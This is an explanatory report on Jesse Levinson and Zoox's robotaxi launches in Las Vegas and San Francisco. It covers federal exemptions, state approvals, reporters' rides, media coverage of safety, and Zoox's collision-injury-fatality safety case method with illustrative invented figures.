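# Jesse Levinson on Zoox's public robotaxi launches in Las Vegas and San Francisco

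## Levinson, the Zoox vehicle and the federal permission it needed

Jesse Levinson is the co-founder and chief technology officer of Zoox, an American company owned by Amazon that designs, builds and runs robotaxis, which are taxis without human drivers. Zoox opened its service to the public in Las Vegas on 10 September 2025 and to invited riders in San Francisco on 18 November 2025. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over the driving. Five weeks before the Las Vegas opening, Zoox settled a three-year dispute with the US government over whether such a vehicle complied with the law.

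Levinson has worked on self-driving cars since he was at Princeton and Stanford. He took part in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest for driverless cars in mock city traffic, and in 2014 he founded Zoox with Tim Kentley-Klay, an Australian designer. Aicha Evans, a former Intel executive, became chief executive in 2019, and Amazon bought the company the next year for more than $1.2 billion. By the time GeekWire interviewed Levinson in 2021, he and Evans were leading Zoox as a separate company inside Amazon. He called the sale "a little bit unexpected" and said Zoox had valued its independence because most large buyers would probably have wanted the technology for some other purpose. Amazon accepted Zoox's original plan to move people around cities.

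### The vehicle and the case for building it

Levinson has called the robotaxi a carriage and a "people-mover". Four passengers sit in two rows that face each other. The vehicle drives equally well in either direction, all four wheels steer, and the doors slide open. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) sit at the four top corners, and each corner has a 270-degree view. The vehicle has no mirrors because the driving software doesn't need them. Its top speed is 75 miles per hour. Remote staff can help when it encounters something unusual.

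Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi business, instead modifies ordinary road-legal cars and keeps their human controls. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in January 2025 that this was because cars certified to federal standards must have those controls, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025). Zoox has also fitted Toyota Highlanders with its sensors and software, but it uses them for testing, with a human driver supervising. In any claim about experience, a supervised mile is weaker evidence than a driverless mile, meaning one on a public road with no human driver in the vehicle.

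Levinson told GeekWire that building a new vehicle would prove the easier path, though he concedes that most people see it as the harder one. He argued that anyone building a safety-critical system needs to own all of it to "certify and validate it". He also argued that a new vehicle made economic sense. By his figure, people use their cars about 4 percent of the time, while a shared robotaxi can carry riders day and night and spread its cost over all of them. A company that runs its own fleet can also make design choices that would not suit a car sold to a family. *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026* (Gerut, 2025) quotes Levinson as saying at a Fortune conference in December 2025 that the cars of the past century "were all designed for human drivers", down to their shape and components. In his view, Waymo's converted cars could not match Zoox's cabin, which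 has facing seats and a screen for each passenger.

The economic argument is reasonable on its face, though in December 2025 Levinson still expected Zoox to need several years to earn enough to matter to Amazon. The certification argument held up less well. If Levinson meant federal certification as well as engineering tests, owning the whole vehicle caused the difficulty, because Zoox then spent three years answering questions that a converted car with its pedals and mirrors does not raise.

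### Rules written around a driver

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls. Its Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are minimum requirements for features such as brakes, lights, glass and airbags. In general, nobody may sell a vehicle in the United States, or put one into interstate commerce, unless it meets every applicable standard. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA may check them afterwards but does not approve them beforehand.

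Much of the text of the federal rules assumes a person at the wheel. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, a formal demand for information issued in September 2022, covers many of the points where the rules do not fit the vehicle. The rules define a driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", but the Zoox vehicle has no driver and no steering control system. They also define a control as a part that the driver operates by hand, and they require each vehicle to have powered windshield wipers. NHTSA asked where the inside mirror was and how Zoox had decided which end of a vehicle that runs both ways was the front, since many provisions depend on that choice. The missing steering wheel did not in itself breach the standards, because NHTSA had changed them on that point earlier in 2022.

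Zoox had certified the vehicle on 30 June 2022 and attached a label declaring that it complied. In its reply to the order, Zoox (2022) defended the decision on two grounds, the first of which was legal. It argued that because the governing statute defines a safety standard as a minimum standard of performance, NHTSA should read each rule in light of its safety purpose and not insist on particular equipment. As precedent, Zoox noted that in 1999 the agency had read a rule on engine starters flexibly so that a hybrid car could shut off and restart its engine. The agency had later accepted that a vehicle's own systems, and not only a driver's foot, could apply the brake under a rule that referred to a brake being "depressed".

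Zoox's other ground was testing. The company said it had assessed twenty of the applicable standards using NHTSA's published procedures as written and four with minor adjustments. It said it had assessed three more using its own way of applying the controls, with the rest of the procedure unchanged.

Zoox's legal argument was respectable, but it went further than those two precedents. In both, NHTSA had been lenient about how a piece of equipment worked. Zoox needed the agency to accept that a vehicle could lack equipment named in a rule, such as wipers.

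NHTSA was not persuaded, and on 3 March 2023 it opened an audit query, an inquiry into how a manufacturer has met its obligations. In the opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2023), the agency said it would consider how far the certification rested on tests Zoox had devised "unilaterally" or on Zoox's own judgement that certain standards did not apply. In 2024 three NHTSA employees inspected the vehicle at a Zoox site in Las Vegas. Their report, which the agency sent to Zoox that December, listed "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. They found no brake pedal, rearview mirrors, windshield wipers or defoggers, and the windshields were the wrong type of glass.

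The Washington Post obtained the report from state regulators and made it public in March 2025, in the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried. Zoox answered that mirrors, wipers and a foot pedal make sense for human drivers and that its "AI driver" does not rely on them. Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, agreed in part. He said the findings did not necessarily make the vehicle unsafe and had no bearing on how well its software handled traffic, but the glass still mattered because a windshield protects the people behind it whoever is driving. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called it "a big screwup". Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Zoox's whole strategy had been to get on the road and "ask forgiveness later".

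Koopman's reading is harsh but has some support. Manufacturers could already apply for an exemption, which is NHTSA's permission to operate a vehicle that does not meet certain federal safety standards, and the agency later called Zoox an "outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicle instead. In Zoox's favour, applying for an exemption looked unpromising in 2022. NHTSA had never granted a commercial exemption to an autonomous passenger vehicle. Its separate programme for research and demonstrations covered 347 automated vehicles between 2016 and 2024, but all were imports, and the agency did not open the programme to American-built vehicles until April 2025.

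### The demonstration exemption of August 2025

Zoox applied to the newly opened programme on 5 June 2025. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), the company still maintained that it had certified the vehicle in good faith on a "reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It recognised that NHTSA read them differently and said it would keep its existing robotaxis on public roads while the agency considered the request.

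NHTSA granted the exemption on 4 August 2025 and closed the inquiry the same day. According to the closing summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Zoox had to cover or remove every statement that the vehicle complied with the standards. The inquiry involved 64 vehicles, and Zoox had already withdrawn some 2023 models from public roads. The agency cited the exemption as its reason for closing the inquiry and did not rule on whether the 2022 certification had been false.

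As conditions of its permission, NHTSA (2025) barred Zoox from collecting fares and allowed no more than fifty vehicles on the road at once until the company had filed a month's reports and met with the agency. It also set the outer limits of the vehicles' operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a robotaxi is designed to drive. Zoox could use roads with speed limits of up to 25 miles per hour in San Francisco and 45 in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. It could not run in heavy rain, heavy fog or smoke, or winds above 25 miles per hour. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty at all times, ready to stop any vehicle. Staff could drive a vehicle remotely only for short jobs, such as recovering one that was stuck.

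Zoox had one business day to report a crash or an injury, and five to report a vehicle that had blocked a traffic lane for more than two minutes and needed outside help. It also had to file monthly reports covering smaller events, including hard braking and unplanned help from remote staff. Both public launches took place under this permission, which is why the first riders paid nothing. The permission was due to expire on 4 August 2026.

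### The commercial exemption of July 2026

Charging for rides required a different exemption, under a different section of the law and with a stricter test. Zoox applied for it on 22 August 2025, before the Las Vegas service opened. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), an applicant must fit one of four legal grounds, and NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the safety law. Zoox chose the ground that full compliance would stop it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. In practice, it had to show that its vehicle was that safe without the required equipment.

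NHTSA granted the exemption, which took effect on 31 July 2026, four days before the earlier one ran out, and lasts two years. It waives parts of eight standards, which cover windshield defrosting, windshield wiping, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, protection in interior impacts, glass, and protection in crashes. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years. It had 105 at the time, and NHTSA issued an interim rule alongside the grant so that a commercial exemption could cover vehicles already built.

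NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the vehicle's hardware systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", according to a Reuters report published by Claims Journal as *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). He was more guarded about the software, which NHTSA still wanted to be sure would "operate appropriately". Zoox must therefore file extra reports on crashes and on vehicles that stop where they should not. It must also publish maps of where it operates and keep its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* adds a system of "Operational Authorizations", which the agency can update and expand as the driving technology matures. Morrison said NHTSA could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems.

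In granting the exemption, NHTSA made no finding that Zoox drives better than people do, and it could not have made such a finding a condition. The brake standard requires a pedal, for example, so the agency could ask whether a vehicle without one stops in as short a distance as a vehicle with one. No federal standard covers whether the software brakes at the right moment for a child in the road. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the grant, in which NHTSA wrote that there are "no performance requirements" for a driving system that replaces a human and that in an exemption case it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance". NHTSA is funding a consortium that has three years to help create the first performance requirements for these systems.

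Until then, the agency regulates driving software mostly after problems arise. In a software recall, for example, a company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and corrects it by changing the vehicle's software. Cathy Chase, president of the group Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that there was "no evidence yet" that autonomous vehicles are safe. The exemption does not support such a broad claim either, because NHTSA did not decide whether they are safe.

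Levinson had set a higher standard than the law did. In the 2021 interview, he said a company must be able to call its vehicle "unambiguously and quantifiably significantly safer than humans" before releasing it. To show that, Zoox would have to compare its crashes per driverless mile with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. NHTSA granted the exemption on other grounds, and Zoox's own attempt to show it is part of its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

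### What the states still decide

A federal exemption covers the vehicle, but a company also needs a state's permission to run it without a driver and to charge passengers. Both exemptions left those state powers in place. California requires autonomous vehicles to comply with the federal standards, so Wansley wondered in early 2025 how the state's Department of Motor Vehicles could keep letting Zoox test without some exemption from NHTSA. Once Zoox had one, that objection no longer applied, but the company still lacked the right to charge. Even under the commercial exemption, fares remained subject to state and local approvals, according to Claims Journal. When Zoox received that exemption, it said it was working with regulators in California and Nevada to meet the requirements for paid rides, Smart Cities Dive reported.

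Levinson said in December 2025 that paid rides would depend on both federal and state approval. Zoox began charging in Las Vegas on 10 August 2026, ten days after the exemption took effect. TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026) shows that rides in San Francisco were still free that September.

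## The staged opening in two cities and how it was reported

In both cities, Zoox first admitted employees, then their friends and families, then people who had signed up as early riders. In Las Vegas, it then opened the service to anyone with its app and began charging eleven months later. In San Francisco, the service was still free and open only to early riders in December 2026.

### Las Vegas

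Zoox began testing in Las Vegas in 2019 with retrofitted Toyota Highlanders, and its own vehicle has run on the city's roads since June 2023, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Zoox launches its Las Vegas robotaxi service* (2025). The first route was a one-mile loop near the company's depot, EVMagz reported, and testing later spread to the Strip. In 2025 Zoox started a small pilot for early riders, and in the last weeks before the opening it gave previews to invited guests.

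From 10 September 2025, any adult with the app could request a free ride in Las Vegas, but only between five places: Resorts World, Area15, Topgolf, New York-New York and Luxor. The longest trip was about three miles, according to *Amazon's Zoox launches its robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, an Associated Press report in the Butler Eagle. Mathews (2025), in *Amazon-owned Zoox launches free, limited public service in Las Vegas*, put the fleet at about 50 vehicles across the two cities, most of them in Nevada. NHTSA's initial limit was also 50 vehicles.

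Zoox began charging fares on 10 August 2026. It adds charges for distance and time to a base rate and shows the full price before the rider books, but declined to give more detail, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026). KTNV's *Zoox to begin charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* mentions possible extra fees at the airport and at venues such as the Sphere. Zoox said its prices would be similar to the "comfort" tier of other ride-hailing companies, a tier that The Star's *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) puts at 20 to 40 percent above a standard ride. In September TechSpot described the fares as slightly higher than standard Uber and Lyft fares.

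Williams (2026) reported in *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone* that Zoox started airport rides, its first such service anywhere, on 3 September 2026. Zoox added booking through the Uber app on 16 November. It was still a small operation. Axios reported in *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) that by August Zoox's hundred or so robotaxis had also carried people in San Francisco, Austin and Miami.

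### San Francisco

Zoox has tested cars with safety drivers in San Francisco since 2017. In November 2024 it announced that it would bring the robotaxi to SoMa, a district south of downtown, for employees only. In a statement published by The Robot Report, Levinson counted San Francisco as the company's third robotaxi city, after Foster City and Las Vegas. By late October 2025 employees' friends and families could also ride in parts of SoMa, the Mission and the Design District, according to GrowSF's *Zoox Launches Select Passenger Rides in San Francisco* (2025).

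On 18 November 2025 Zoox began offering rides in San Francisco to people on a waitlist it had opened on the day of the Las Vegas launch. These riders, whom it calls Zoox Explorers, ride free in return for feedback. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that they could travel anywhere within an area covering most of the same three districts. Zoox therefore restricted who could ride more than it had in Las Vegas, but gave riders more choice of destination. Korosec (2025), in *Zoox to begin offering robotaxi rides to public in San Francisco*, wrote that it was "not a large-scale public launch, nor a commercial one".

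In March 2026 Zoox announced a larger service area, running from the Marina to Noe Valley and along the eastern waterfront, and again let employees try it before the Explorers, according to ABC7 News' *Zoox is expanding to more neighborhoods in San Francisco. Here's where* (2026). In May it opened the Rider Lounge, a downtown storefront where people still on the waitlist can take a free loop ride. In June it added trips to eight restaurants and several landmarks.

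The latest expansion, in December 2026, added eight neighbourhoods, including the Sunset, the Richmond and Bayview. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* that the service now runs from 7 am to 2 am every day. The waitlist remains, and Zoox has given no date for removing it.

Zoox needs approval from both the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides in San Francisco. According to TechSpot, in September 2026 Zoox said it had applied to the DMV for a deployment permit, and the commission did not list the company as authorised to run a paid service. Maxwell mentions no approval from either agency in December.

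### Levinson's statements and his timetable

In his prepared statement for the Las Vegas opening, Levinson said the idea "was never to make a car drive itself" but to create a new mode of transport, and he called the launch "only the beginning". Robotics & Automation News (2025) printed his statement and a separate one from Evans, who talked about the industry's progress and "making every ride a delightful experience". Levinson called the service "safer", but neither he nor Evans gave a figure.

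Levinson was more specific with the Las Vegas Review-Journal. He called the service "the very first version" of ride-hailing in a Zoox robotaxi, with "a few dozen" vehicles, and said he expected prices to be competitive with other ride-hailing options. He also said the system could drive "significantly more safely than a human driver" in the places where Zoox may operate. As support, he cited hundreds of thousands of miles in robotaxis in Las Vegas, millions more in the Highlanders and even more simulated driving. Those figures don't measure how often the vehicles crashed, and most of the real miles came from cars with a human supervisor on board.

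Levinson also promised "a bunch more" stops before the end of 2025 and "lots more early next year". But there were seven stops when GeekWire's staff tried the service in early December, and still seven when The Philadelphia Inquirer published a columnist's account in March 2026. None of the launch reports suggests that a regulator had to approve new stops. Zoox sets up its pickup zones with partner venues, so negotiations with casinos may have taken time, but the company has not explained the slow pace.

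Zoox had once planned to charge fares by the end of 2025, but at the September launch a spokesperson told Mathews only that paid rides would follow regulatory approval. In December, Jesse Levinson told a Fortune conference that he expected fares to begin in Las Vegas in early 2026 and in the San Francisco Bay Area later that year, provided that federal and state regulators agreed, Gerut reported.

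Zoox began charging fares in Las Vegas in August 2026, at least four months late if "early 2026" means by the end of March. The wait for NHTSA's commercial exemption appears to explain the delay, since Zoox was charging within two weeks of getting it. But Zoox was partly responsible because it did not apply until August 2025. It is also unknown whether Zoox would have been ready to charge in the spring if NHTSA had granted the exemption sooner.

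When Maxwell wrote, the Bay Area forecast had three weeks left to run and there was no sign of fares. Zoox can't charge for rides until California agrees, but it is unclear whether the state has been slow or the company applied late. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported in Newsday that California regulators "still have to approve Zoox's application" to charge. Ten months later Carly Wyatt, Zoox's vice president of communications and marketing, told The New York Times that the company was trying to get its permit as fast as it could and that this was "a couple-month process". She did not blame the state for the overall pace, saying, "We own the fact that we're taking these baby steps."

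Zoox had also hoped to open San Francisco to all passengers in 2026, according to the Butler Eagle. The company has not said why it is keeping the waitlist, but the most likely reason is a shortage of vehicles, since it was spreading a small fleet over four cities.

Levinson came closest to discussing the delays in August 2026, when he told Axios that Amazon had understood from the start that the project would need more time and money than Zoox projected. He put the cost of scaling up at "double-digit billions" of dollars. Amazon did not respond when Axios asked about his remarks. At the Fortune conference he had said that over the next few years a robotaxi would earn "quite a bit more" than it costs to run, but a free service could not provide evidence for that.

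### What reporters found on board

The reporters who rode in Las Vegas mostly enjoyed the rides. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Zoox Las Vegas robotaxi* describes four rides soon after the launch, all smooth, with an average wait of about 15 minutes. The vehicle kept to posted speed limits. On a ride with the columnist, Levinson explained that the vehicle goes through a light that has just turned yellow but stops if the light has been yellow for too long. As he spoke, a pickup truck ran the red light where the Zoox had stopped two seconds earlier.

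Five people from GeekWire took two vehicles to dinner in December 2025, and GeekWire's *Stars on the ceiling, Cher on the speakers* calls the ride "a hit". They liked sitting face to face, which supports Levinson's claim in *Amazon's ride-hailing exec wants to 'move people around' in robotaxis* (Rogelberg, 2025) that the cabin is "dramatically more social" than a Waymo's. They missed the live picture of surrounding traffic that Waymo shows its passengers, and human help seemed harder to reach. Because the service had so few stops, the writer thought it "more of a novelty" than reliable transport. GeekWire disclosed that its sponsored-content arm was in town working in partnership with Amazon's cloud business at a conference that business ran.

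Kathleen O'Brien, a retired newspaper columnist, wrote the most critical ride report. In *With driverless taxi service a part of Philly's very near future* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), she describes a smooth, quiet trip on which the vehicle failed to detect speed bumps with faded paint on a casino access road. The cabin display reached 41 miles per hour, above the 35 she gives as the state-approved limit. At the Excalibur's valet entrance, the vehicle sat behind stopped cars for "several long minutes" while the next lane moved. She had waited 19 minutes for that ride. When the app quoted 20 minutes for the return, she took a Lyft, whose driver nearly hit two jaywalkers.

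A reporter for heise online's *Tried out* planned to run errands away from the Strip but never managed the trip. He chose an intersection inside the service area, but the app showed no available vehicles. He later worked out that Zoox served fixed stations, eight at the time, and that some appeared and disappeared during the day. He compared the service to a slightly more flexible bus.

San Francisco is much less well covered. Axios toured the city in a Zoox with Levinson, but its article is about features, money and strategy, not how the vehicle drove. Levinson had also taken InsideEVs around Las Vegas during the CES technology show, before the service opened to the public. Both rides gave reporters a good chance to question the co-founder, but they were poor tests of what an ordinary customer gets.

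These accounts are good evidence about comfort, waiting and the app, but weak evidence about safety, because nearly every taxi ride ends without a crash, whether a person or software is driving.

### What a small, free service can teach

Some of the problems in these accounts are ones a trial should reveal. Engineers can learn from a blocked valet lane that the software waits when a person would change lanes, and from failed bookings that the app does not explain the stops. Limiting riders to a few stops also lets a company test each driveway and route thoroughly and post staff where newcomers need help. If something goes wrong, it affects few people.

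The limits that make such a trial manageable also restrict what it can show about a bigger service. Good performance on a few familiar routes is weak evidence of how the vehicle will handle streets it has not driven. A fleet of 50 meets rare dangers less often than one of 2,500, so a year without a serious incident is less reassuring. Free rides do not show what people would pay, and passengers forgive more when they have paid nothing. As the GeekWire writer put it, "it's hard to complain". Many riders on the Strip are visitors who may want to try a robotaxi once, so their interest does not show whether people would rely on one to get to work.

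O'Brien's return trip suggests that a rider may choose a paid ride over a free one if the wait for the free one is long enough. Whether waits would shorten in a larger service depends on whether the number of vehicles grows faster than the number of customers, which a trial with a waitlist or a handful of stops artificially limits. The Las Vegas fares, introduced eleven months after the public opening, gave Zoox its first real evidence on price.

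Axios reported that Zoox had carried nearly one million riders by early August 2026. A few days earlier, the Associated Press reported the company's own figure as "more than half a million". Both could be true, but they give very different impressions of the service's size. Neither total is directly comparable with Waymo's figure of about 500,000 a week, which is for trips. Zoox counts riders, so a full vehicle presumably adds four to its total.

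### How the coverage dealt with safety

The table compares twelve reports. Its last two columns cover only Zoox's own safety figures and Zoox's own recalls or safety problems.

| Report | Date | Did the reporter ride? | Safety figures for Zoox | Earlier recalls or problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas Review-Journal, launch story | September 2025 | No ride described | Test mileage, from Levinson | April 2025 crash and recall |
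| Mathews | September 2025 | No ride described | None | Software updates after incidents |
| Butler Eagle | September 2025 | No ride described | None | None |
| Las Vegas Review-Journal, ride column | Soon after launch | Yes | None | None |
| Newsday | November 2025 | No ride described | None | None |
| ConsumerAffairs | November 2025 | No ride described | None | Inquiry into sudden braking |
| GeekWire | December 2025 | Yes | None | None |
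| The Philadelphia Inquirer | March 2026 | Yes | None | None |
| Funk and O'Neil | July 2026 | No, but quoted a rider | None | None specific to Zoox |
| Axios | August 2026 | Yes, with Levinson | Total mileage | None |
| Claims Journal | August 2026 | No ride described | Total mileage | None |
| Maxwell | December 2026 | No ride described | None | July 2026 recall |

None of the twelve reports included a crash rate for Zoox. The four by reporters who rode contain a good deal about the seats but no mention of a Zoox recall, and the four that covered recalls or earlier problems did not describe a ride. Twelve reports are too few to characterise the coverage as a whole. At least one of the reporters who rode knew about a recall. Mick Akers of the Review-Journal covered the April crash and recall in his launch story but left them out of his ride column.

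ConsumerAffairs' *Zoox opens San Francisco robotaxi service* was the most sceptical report on that city's opening. It argued that Zoox had published far less safety data than Waymo and that riders' trust might depend on closing the gap. It also wrongly described the Las Vegas rides as "waitlist-based", when anyone with the app could book one.

The New York Times report of September 2026, as TechSpot relays it, is mainly about a small company trying to win over a city where Waymo is already familiar. Zoox had about 100 vehicles, compared with Waymo's nearly 4,000. It was sponsoring festivals and sending riders to local restaurants, which Wyatt called a "community-first approach". TechSpot uses other companies to illustrate the risks of driverless cars in San Francisco, including Cruise, which took its cars off the road in 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian.

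Funk and O'Neil (2026) focused on missing data in *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light*, their Associated Press report on the commercial exemption. They gave only half the fleet limit that NHTSA had set, but they quoted Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, who said of Zoox's plans that "there really was no data behind the promises". They also reported a complaint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, that most robotaxi companies do not report how many miles their vehicles drive. Without the mileage, nobody outside a company can work out its crash rate. Comparing raw crash counts with those of human drivers would be unfair to the companies, because they report minor bumps that most people never would.

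## How Zoox calculated that it was ready

Levinson said in June 2025 that building the safety case had been Zoox's biggest technical challenge. The company had to make the robotaxi drive more safely than a human in the same environment, he said, and also "prove that it's that safe". He was talking to Maya Ajmera, head of Society for Science, an American organisation that runs student science competitions. The quotation comes from CEOInterviews' *Jesse Levinson on autonomous vehicle safety*, a page on a quotation site. Vargas does not quote that sentence in *Society alum revving towards future autonomous vehicles*, the society's own account of the conversation, but paraphrases a similar point, that Zoox puts numbers on its data to build public trust.

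In March 2025, Levinson told the HumanX technology conference in Las Vegas that a driver-assistance system can be "cool" even if it only works sometimes, but that a car without a driver has to work 99.9 percent of the time, with "a lot of nines", according to PYMNTS's *Zoox CTO*. The extra nines are needed because a robotaxi that drove 99.9 percent of its miles without a crash would crash once every thousand miles. A human driver who crashes twice in a million miles drives 99.9998 percent of them without a crash.

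At the same conference, he compared the robotaxi's backup systems to the spare engines that let an aircraft land after one has failed. In Fox Business' *Fleet of Amazon-backed self-driving taxis will soon hit the Las Vegas streets*, he added that Zoox had tried to build "the safest possible vehicle" for a crash, with airbags that envelop the passengers. Backups make it less likely that a broken part will cause a crash, and airbags limit the harm in one, but neither does much for a cyclist if the software misjudges them while every part is working.

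Levinson also recalled that "a lot of really good engineers" at Zoox had argued for keeping a steering wheel and pedals until the company could show that a human rarely needed to take over. He called this "a comfort blanket". The controls would also have provided evidence, because engineers learn where the software might have failed each time a supervising driver takes over. Zoox gave up the chance to collect that evidence in the robotaxi itself, so it had to rely more on calculation to judge whether the vehicle was ready.

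### From hazards to tests

Zoox explained its method in August 2026, eleven months after it opened in Las Vegas and in the week it began charging for rides there. Its explanation, which CleanTechnica published as *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*, divides the risk into three parts: the driving software, the vehicle and the company's operations.

Zoox starts with hazard analysis, a systematic search for what could go wrong. It uses several standard techniques, which tend to reveal different problems. In one, engineers imagine that a part has failed and trace the effects. In another, they start from a bad outcome, such as a collision, and work back to its possible causes. In a third, they look for dangers that arise when every part works as intended but the parts interact badly, as when a remote worker approves a route using a picture that is a few seconds old. The results influence the design,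 including which parts need a backup, and provide scenarios for testing.

Zoox tests the software with two kinds of simulation. The first uses synthetic scenarios. A search program varies the conditions to find those in which a simulated collision is most likely, then generates finer variations of the worst cases. This finds weaknesses quickly, but because the search favors dangerous conditions, the raw results would make the software look far more dangerous than it is. Zoox therefore weights the results by how often its fleet meets each situation on real roads. To use invented figures, if one in every hundred simulated runs of a difficult left turn ends in a collision, and the fleet meets such a turn once every 10,000 miles, that turn adds one collision per million miles to the estimate.

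The weighting is only as accurate as the exposure data behind it. Data from a small fleet can give an accurate count of common left turns, but it provides little basis for estimating how often a rare hazard occurs, and none if the fleet has never encountered that hazard.

The second kind replays recordings from the fleet through the latest software, and machine learning picks out the rare and dangerous moments. The scenes are real, so engineers don't have to guess what a busy street looks like. But a recorded cyclist rides the same way whatever the new software does, unless the engineers model how people would react.

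Some situations are hard to simulate and rarely appear in recordings, especially those that are difficult for sensors to perceive. Zoox stages them on closed courses, where it can repeat them safely.

The robotaxi also has a separate collision checker. The main software locates the vehicle, perceives its surroundings, predicts what other road users will do, plans a path and controls the vehicle as it follows that path. The checker uses its own perception and algorithms to examine the planned path, and can intervene if it calculates that the path is unsafe. Like the spare engine in Levinson's analogy, it is a backup. It helps most when the two systems fail for different reasons. If they depend on the same sensors, thick smoke could blind both at once.

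Before Zoox clears new software for driverless use, it tests the software on public roads in retrofitted Toyotas, with a human monitoring. According to Fox Business, these test vehicles have the same sensors as the robotaxi. The tests are therefore good evidence about what the software perceives and decides, but weaker evidence about how the robotaxi handles, because the Toyotas have a different shape and do not steer with all four wheels.

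For the vehicle, Zoox follows ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars. Engineers rate how critical each hazard is, set requirements to match, and then introduce faults to see whether the vehicle can keep working or reach a safe state. Zoox also says it designs to meet the purpose of the federal standards it is exempt from, treating its sensor-cleaning system much as it would a windshield wiper. NHTSA's finding that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one supports this part of the case.

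Operations include the work of TeleGuidance tacticians, Zoox's name for the remote staff who send guidance to a robotaxi when it requests help. They may approve or suggest a route, but the vehicle still drives itself. Zoox estimates the risk that they make a mistake or that their tools malfunction, and adds it to the total. This is sensible because a robotaxi is most likely to request help in the situations its software handles worst.

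### How CIF decides what Zoox releases

Zoox combines the three parts in its main safety measure, CIF, which stands for collision, injury and fatality. CIF is an estimate of how many miles the fleet would drive, on average, per collision, per injury and per fatality. Even minor injuries count, whether the person hurt is a passenger, a pedestrian or someone in another car.

Zoox uses CIF to decide whether changes can go out. Before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operating procedures, it updates the safety case and checks whether the combined estimate still meets its targets. If not, the change should not go out. A software update that made driving slightly riskier could still pass if the total stayed within the targets.

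Zoox estimates a collision rate at each of three levels of severity. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) describes the result as a single number, which is less accurate because a robotaxi could have far fewer minor collisions than human drivers without having far fewer deadly ones.

Zoox concedes that an average of this kind is not enough. A child running out between parked cars may be so rare that failing to stop would hardly change the estimate. The company therefore keeps a separate set of simulated emergencies, many involving pedestrians and cyclists, in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as what Zoox calls a "nominal" human driver. It also tracks near misses and traffic violations. These checks close an important gap, although the simulations only require the robotaxi to match a human driver, which is a lower standard than the one for CIF.

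### The human benchmark and a worked example

Zoox sets its CIF targets by comparison with a human benchmark built from public data. NHTSA provides a sample of crashes reported to the police and a count of fatal crashes. Zoox also uses federal estimates of the miles Americans drive and data from a large research programme that recorded volunteers' everyday driving in their own cars. These recordings can capture minor bumps that never reach the police, and without them the benchmark would make human drivers look safer than they are.

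The company then separates the data by road speed and weights each group to match the roads its robotaxis use. It checks the result against miles and events from its own test fleet.

Zoox has not published its figures, but an example with invented ones shows how the calculation works. Suppose the company is estimating collisions alone.

| Source of risk | Collisions per million miles (invented) | Miles per collision |
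|---|---|---|
| Driving software | 0.50 | 2 million |
| Vehicle | 0.10 | 10 million |
| Operations | 0.05 | 20 million |
| Total | 0.65 | 1.54 million |

To get the overall distance per collision, Zoox has to add the rates in the middle column and divide a million miles by the sum. This assumes that each collision belongs to only one source, so that none is counted twice. Adding the distances in the right column would give 32 million miles per collision, which can't be right, because a robotaxi with three sources of risk can't be safer than one with only the first.

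If human drivers had 2.0 collisions per million miles on slow roads and 1.0 on faster ones, and the robotaxi did 80 percent of its driving on slow roads, the benchmark would be 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 1.0, or 1.8 collisions per million miles. The robotaxi's rate would then be about 2.8 times lower than the human one (1.8 ÷ 0.65).

The mix of roads affects how safe the robotaxi appears, even when its driving does not change. If the robotaxi used only slow roads and its own rate stayed at 0.65, the benchmark would rise to 2.0 and the robotaxi would appear 3.1 times safer. A benchmark for San Francisco, where the 2025 exemption limited Zoox to roads of up to 25 miles per hour, should therefore differ from one for Las Vegas.

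Road speed is the only such adjustment Zoox explains in detail. The robotaxi stays off the road in heavy rain and fog, while people often drive in both, so a benchmark that included those miles would be too easy to beat. Zoox says it tailors the comparison to its operational design domain, which may solve this problem, but it does not say how the comparison accounts for weather.

CIF covers driving within the operational design domain, but a vehicle can leave that domain by accident. In June 2026 an empty robotaxi entered a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), although its federal permission ruled out operating in such smoke. An estimate for the robotaxi would miss events like this unless Zoox also counted the risk of its vehicles straying into conditions they are supposed to avoid.

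### The missing target and result

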